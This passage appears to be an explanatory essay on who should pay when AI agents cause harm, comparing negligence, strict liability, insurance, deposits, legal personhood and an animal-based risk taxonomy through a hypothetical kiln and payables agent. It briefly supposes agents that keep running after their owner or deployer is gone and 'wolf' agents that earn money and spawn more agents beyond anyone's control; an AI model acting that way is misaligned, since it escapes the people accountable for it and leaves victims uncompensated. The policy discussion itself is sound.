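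The choice between negligence and strict liability matters more for larger losses. A strictly liable developer has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the losses it prevents, even one that no court would consider in a negligence case. Critics reply that the developer would also pay for accidents it could not have prevented, and might withdraw useful products. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence claims can still push companies towards better testing, as they have in computer security.

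Defenders of strict liability can answer that a product may not be worth selling if its customers would not pay enough to cover the harm it causes. If customers would pay enough, the seller can include the cost of accidents in the price. Otherwise that cost would fall on people like the neighbour.

Fault may also be fairly easy to prove in some cases. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, points out that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court could infer fault without examining the car's software. The same reasoning might work for a kiln that overheats, but it would work less well for an agent that closes an invoice, because closing an invoice looks like normal behaviour.

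Strict liability still requires lawmakers to choose who pays. Axios lists four candidates, which are the model's maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised the agent and the user. Lior thinks leading AI developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, and that companies which host or deploy a model should share it if their choices contributed to the harm. If the law required one of them to pay the neighbour in full first, they could argue over their shares afterwards.

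### Who is in the driver's seat

British law already shifts responsibility away from the driver when a car drives itself. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives in that mode. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

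Interface proposes applying this approach to AI agents through five levels of autonomy. At levels 1 and 2, the user closely supervises narrow tasks and bears most of the liability. Responsibility begins to move to the developer at levels 3 and 4, and the developer bears more of it at level 5, where the agent acts with minimal human involvement. On this scale, the developer of an agent that pays invoices at 2:40 a.m. would bear more liability than the developer of an assistant that only drafts payments. Under OpenAI's terms, by contrast, the customer is responsible however much the agent does alone.

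The comparison with cars is imperfect because a car's manufacturer decides when the car can drive itself, whereas Northmoor decided to let its agent pay invoices under £10,000 without approval. If a user's liability fell as its agent became more autonomous, Northmoor could reduce its own liability by removing supervision. Interface partly addresses this problem by suggesting separate standards of care, which would make users responsible for how they configure an agent and developers responsible for its safeguards. Northmoor would then be responsible for the payment limit, and Tallyworks for how the agent uses its notes.

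Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues for the opposite starting point. He reasons that whoever receives an output chooses whether to act on it. A model's reply does nothing until the agent acts on it, and the owner chose to use the agent, so the final responsibility lies with the owner. He makes an exception for serious bugs, which remain the provider's responsibility. The argument is convincing for choices the owner can see, such as the payment limit, but much weaker for instructions that Tallyworks keeps hidden, since Northmoor cannot refuse instructions it does not know about.

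### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have proposed borrowing from medieval English law on animals. They sort AI systems by the risk the systems pose and by whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for them (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*).

| | Someone is accountable | No one is accountable |
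|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have modified |
| Higher risk | Pit bull: software that prioritises emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents |

One proposal bases liability for AI systems on how people treat different animals. Owners of systems that resemble Pomeranians or pit bulls would pay for the harm those systems cause, and the pit bulls would need closer regulation. Society mostly tolerates foxes and would do the same with systems that resemble them, although someone who deliberately shared a malicious model could still be liable. Medieval communities killed wolves because nobody could control them or answer for them.

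Northmoor's payables agent would probably be a Pomeranian and its kiln agent a pit bull. But if Northmoor closed down and the kiln agent kept running, the agent could become a wolf without any change to its software. Farrar also presents the Hugging Face intrusion as a version of the wolf scenario, even though OpenAI is easy to find and faces two lawsuits over it. If a pit bull became a wolf whenever its company lost control of it, a company might escape responsibility by being careless.

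The scheme can avoid this if an owner stays accountable after an animal escapes, and only systems that never had an identifiable owner, or no longer have one, count as wolves. Regulators could then use it to identify where compensation is unlikely to work and they need to prevent harm instead. The scheme would not by itself provide money for the neighbour.

### Insurance or a deposit

Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, compares three ways to pay for harm caused by agents that hold their own money. Under sponsor liability, the agent's creator or operator pays for all of the harm. Xu objects that sponsors would keep tight control to limit their exposure, which would restrict what agents can do. But tight control of a kiln benefits the neighbour.

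The other two models set money aside in advance. One would require every agent to carry liability insurance, and the other would require the agent itself to stake cryptocurrency, or deposit it as security for future claims. Agents with poor records would pay higher premiums or need larger stakes. Xu recommends starting with sponsor liability and gradually moving to a mix of insurance and stakes.

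A deposit is an expensive way to cover a rare, large loss. Suppose 1,000 businesses run kiln agents, and together they expect one £300,000 fire a year. Insurance would cost each business about £300 a year, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. If each instead had to deposit the full £300,000, they would tie up £300 million. If each deposited only £10,000, a neighbour whose house burned down would be £290,000 short. Pooling the deposits would amount to setting up an insurer.

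Deposits work better for small, frequent losses, such as duplicate payments. Even then, someone has to decide whether the agent caused the loss before releasing the money, and software on a blockchain cannot inspect physical damage, such as a burnt kiln.

Insurance has a different weakness, because one fault can affect many customers at once. If a bad update overheated 100 kilns in one night, the insurer would owe £30 million after collecting about £300,000 in premiums for that risk. Insurers might refuse to sell such cover, and a legal duty to buy it would then amount to a ban on the agents. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes preparing a federal backstop for catastrophic losses in the United States, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. Under that law, nuclear operators buy private insurance and share larger losses across the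 industry. A backstop could keep insurers in the market, but it could also give them less reason to demand safer agents. The paper therefore also proposes licensing independent organisations to verify AI systems.

### Treating an agent as a defendant

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests giving some agents a limited legal status so that courts can act against them. The proposal does not depend on whether an AI system is conscious. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an agent could be sued without having the right to vote.

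The precedent is maritime law. A ship can cause great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it if nobody pays the claim. The paper describes a hypothetical AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If the system caused harm, a court could seize its money or shut down its software.

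Unlike a ship, an agent may be worth nothing, because it may own nothing and its software may be free to copy. Companies could also abuse legal personhood by giving it to a risky agent with almost no money, then telling victims to sue the agent. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring the agent to hold enough funds or insurance and by also keeping any identifiable owner liable. Personhood would then mainly provide a defendant to name in the claim, and the funds or insurance would pay the compensation.

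### When the deployer has vanished or cannot pay

If Northmoor went bankrupt soon after the kiln fire and had no money left to pay the neighbour, making it strictly liable would not get her house rebuilt, even though she would no longer have to prove carelessness. Making the agent's developer strictly liable would help her more, provided the developer was solvent and within reach of the courts.

If Northmoor had liability insurance, English law would let the neighbour claim directly from the insurer. She would still have to show that Northmoor was liable, and the policy would have to cover the fire. An AI exclusion would therefore matter most to her when Northmoor had no money of its own.

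Compulsory insurance works best if Northmoor, the deployer, goes bankrupt, especially when the insurer has to pay first and recover the money later, as in the automated-vehicle model. A stake also remains available if Northmoor's creditors cannot claim it, but only up to the amount deposited. Legal personhood for the agent helps if the agent has its own assets or insurance.

Insurance can't compensate victims if the deployer never bought it. Britain solves this for cars with the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which uses money from motor insurers to compensate victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. Agents would need a similar fund, and a way to check whether an agent is insured, as number plates allow for cars. Banks and hosting companies could refuse service to any high-risk agent that lacks a registered owner or proof of current insurance. That would also help with an agent that kept running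 after its deployer was gone, because it would lose access to the accounts and servers it needed once its policy expired.
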